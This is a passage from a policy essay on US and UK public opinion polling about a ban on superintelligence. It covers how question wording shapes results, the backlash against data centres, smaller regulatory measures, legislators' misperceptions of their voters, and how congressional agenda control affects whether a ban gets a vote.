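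Americans held a similar view before any of the incidents of 2026. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in September 2023, 63% of 1,118 voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Lawmakers have therefore had about three years to respond to a majority of this size, at least when polls use the more favourable wordings.

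### When the question mentions China or cures

Most voters choose safety over speed when a pollster mentions competition with China, but the wording often makes safety the easier choice. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one meant to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute made "a careful controlled approach" even more appealing by saying it would keep dangerous tools from terrorists. The alternative was moving "as fast as possible" to get extremely powerful AI first. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution.

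Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults a fairer question in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. They found that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in April a majority of voters also preferred stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead to China. But a year earlier, the same firm had found that a majority also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down.

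None of these questions is about stopping, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, comes closer. Most of them thought America must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI altogether. They also hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. Someone can support strict rules despite competition from China and still oppose stopping while China continues, so legislators can learn little about public support for a unilateral ban from polls that favour caution.

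Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June, 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. Only 12% of Americans thought their country was ahead, while 36% thought China was. Most voters have evidently not heard Trump's claim that America leads by a lot, or don't believe it.

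In the 2025 survey, 67% of respondents considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59% said the same of competing with other countries. But 66% also considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it. Many respondents must have accepted reasons on both sides, so a campaign that mentioned only the benefits or only the risk of extinction might change their views considerably.

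### A majority that votes on other things

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue when they vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. A politician can safely ignore a large majority's opinion on an issue if those voters all choose candidates based on the price of food.

Polls can give very different impressions of how much voters care about an issue, depending on whether the pollster names it. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in May 2026 said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But people can easily call one issue urgent when they aren't asked about others. In polls by Navigator, a progressive research group, the share who named AI as a priority tripled, but only from 7% to 21%.

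In the Data for Progress poll, 68 of every 100 voters support the ban and 25 oppose it. Suppose 10% of the opponents would abandon a member of Congress who backed it, perhaps because they work in the industry or own its shares. The member would lose 2.5 votes. If only 2% of the supporters would switch to the member because of the ban, the member would gain about 1.4. The member breaks even when 3.7% of supporters switch, so a small increase in the ban's salience among supporters could make it worth backing even if opinion did not change.

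The midterms may have brought such a change. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. That is far above 3.7%, but the two figures measure different things. A factor can matter to voters who would have chosen the same party anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of extinction could have given the same answer.

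British voters show even less sign of pressing for a ban, since constituents' emails led to only a handful of the signatures on ControlAI's statement.

### What the voters of 2026 wanted

Anger about data centres was the most visible form of the American backlash. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In another poll, only 14% of opponents gave a negative view of AI itself as their top concern, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

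Opposition to data centres also grew without a matching change in opinions of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports opposition at 61%, up 12 percentage points since February and March, while Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable.

Fear of superintelligence is common too, but less common than fear of more familiar harms. In an October survey described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 65% saw a high risk of widespread job losses. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the danger that a ban on superintelligence is mainly meant to address.

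*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Politicians can do much to protect workers without addressing superintelligence. They can also promise human control, as Trump, Xi and Burnham all have, without agreeing on what it requires.

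Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, and Sherrod Brown in Ohio drew on unease about data centres to unseat Republicans. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, ran on protecting children online and on phone-free schools, among other things. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said that "beat China" did not resonate at all in places where it needed to. That suggests one argument against a ban has limited appeal, but voters who are unmoved by it may still not want to prohibit superintelligence.

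Supporters of a ban can reply that voters connect these worries. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the House in Michigan, won his primary partly on anger about data centres and then called for a pause on both data centres and AI models. Someone who attends a meeting about a substation may hear about superintelligence there. Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right, but voters' anger over electricity costs does not oblige a new member of Congress to support Casar's bill.

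### Smaller measures that meet the demand

Lawmakers can offer these voters many measures short of a ban. California and New York have transparency laws, New York is also introducing registration for developers, and Illinois has turned to audits. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In his 2 December speech, Sanders said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit new data centres (Hindustan Times).

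The White House also responded to complaints about electricity. In March 2026 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed its "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", according to RealClearPolling. They promised to build their own energy infrastructure so that households would not pay for it. If they keep the promise, they will remove one of the main objections to data centres and have more electricity for training models.

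In a September poll, about 60% of Americans supported limits on new data centres (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). Such limits can slow the development of superintelligence, because large training runs need data centres. But a town that refuses a site may only send it to the next county, which satisfies the neighbours but leaves the industry's total computing power unchanged. A statewide pause does more, and a pause by Congress would do more still.

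The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that many of these laws are close to what voters prefer. The institute also found that voters would rather have data centres with rules than a ban on them. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted a ban, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules and help for displaced workers. A legislator who votes for audits and worker retraining can therefore claim, with some justification, to be following public opinion.

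The 82% who want companies to demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI are asking for more than a published safety plan. A company can comply with California's and New York's transparency rules, report honestly that it does not know how to control a superintelligence, and keep building one. Few voters will notice that the rules fall short of this demand unless someone points it out.

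### Lawmakers' views, and their guesses about voters

Surveys of legislators would help to distinguish those who disagree with the public from those who misjudge public opinion. Members of Congress rarely answer such surveys, so researchers have often surveyed lower offices instead. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang, 2025) reports on surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. A majority supported government oversight of AI, and support grew among Republicans between the two years. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials decide whether to allow data centres, but they have no power over superintelligence, and the surveys predate the incidents of 2026.

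Politicians often misjudge their constituents' views. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed thousands of state legislative candidates for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). Candidates from both parties thought voters were more conservative than they were, often by more than 10 percentage points. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) that senior congressional aides made similar mistakes, and that aides who relied more on business groups made larger ones.

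These studies did not ask about AI, but lawmakers could make the same mistake about it. An office that hears from technology lobbyists every week and from worried constituents twice a year may conclude that voters want faster AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion" on AI as early as 2023, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

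Giving lawmakers accurate figures on public opinion has had mixed results. In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent some state legislators the results of a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators then voted more closely in line with their constituents than the others did. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 state legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so, and they were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

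The difference may be that the New Mexico legislators were about to vote on the proposal. If so, better polls on superintelligence will have little influence until a vote is near. It is also becoming less plausible for lawmakers to say they don't know what the public thinks. By the end of 2026, Sanders had recited poll results on the Senate floor, and candidates of both parties had just spent months answering questions about data centres.

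### Who decides what gets a vote

A popular bill can fail without anyone voting against it. In Congress, a committee's chair decides whether the committee will consider a bill. If the committee approves the bill, the Speaker largely decides whether the House will debate it, and the majority leader has similar power in the Senate. Members who dislike a popular bill therefore have reason to hope that a chair or leader will spare them a vote on it.

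In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that party leaders use their control of the agenda mainly to prevent votes on bills that would split their own party. Such a split is likely over AI. When Sanders proposed his moratorium on data centres, some Democrats called it "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026). A vote on superintelligence would make those members choose in public between a popular proposal and their own judgement, and members expect their leaders to spare them that choice.

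House members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 of them sign it. Khanna and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, used one in November 2025 to force a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Leaders had resisted for months, and only four Republicans signed. Trump then dropped his opposition, and the House passed the bill 427 to 1, with almost every Republican who had avoided the vote now supporting the bill. A petition for a ban on superintelligence could work the same way, but the Epstein files drew far more public attention, and signing a petition against one's own leaders takes some courage.

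Ministers have even more control in Britain, where the government decides how the Commons spends most of its time. Private members' bills such as Sobel's get 13 Fridays in a normal session. If debate on one runs out of time, a single MP can usually stop it by shouting "object".

### The Democratic majority

From January 2027 Democrats will choose the chairs and set the agenda in both chambers. The superintelligence bill stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally replace him as chair. She has shown more interest in standards than in prohibition. In 2024 she and senators from both parties introduced a bill to establish in law the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested advanced models.

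The party's leaders have a similar record. In 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, helped write an AI plan that called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on research and innovation. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a commission on AI and the "innovation economy", with Ted Lieu as one of its chairs. Lieu wants a kill switch and has warned about extinction, so the commission may take the risks seriously. But its name suggests that Jeffries hopes to win over the industry as well as regulate it.

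Jeffries has also shown how a leader can avoid taking a position. When campaigners urged him in late 2025 to fight federal preemption of state AI laws, he reportedly said that the issue had not been brought to him yet. Emily Peterson-Cassin of the campaign group Demand Progress replied, "It's not enough" (Common Dreams). Jeffries could give the same answer about a ban on superintelligence until a committee approves one.

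Other Democrats have been more forceful without endorsing a ban. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing, according to Common Dreams. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to "plant new forests" for the paper. Subpoenas could produce useful evidence, including internal test results that companies have kept from Congress, but they also let a committee look tough for a year or two while it postpones a decision.

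Brad Carson, who co-founded the Public First network of super PACs, told Politico that the issue will be a litmus test in 2028 and will force politicians in both parties to take a critical stance on technology. A presidential primary could well draw more attention to the issue, since candidates would have to tell the same audience what they would do about superintelligence. But they could pass Carson's test by supporting audits and attacking data centres. The test would help the Sanders and Casar bill only if enough primary voters rejected a candidate for going no further than that.
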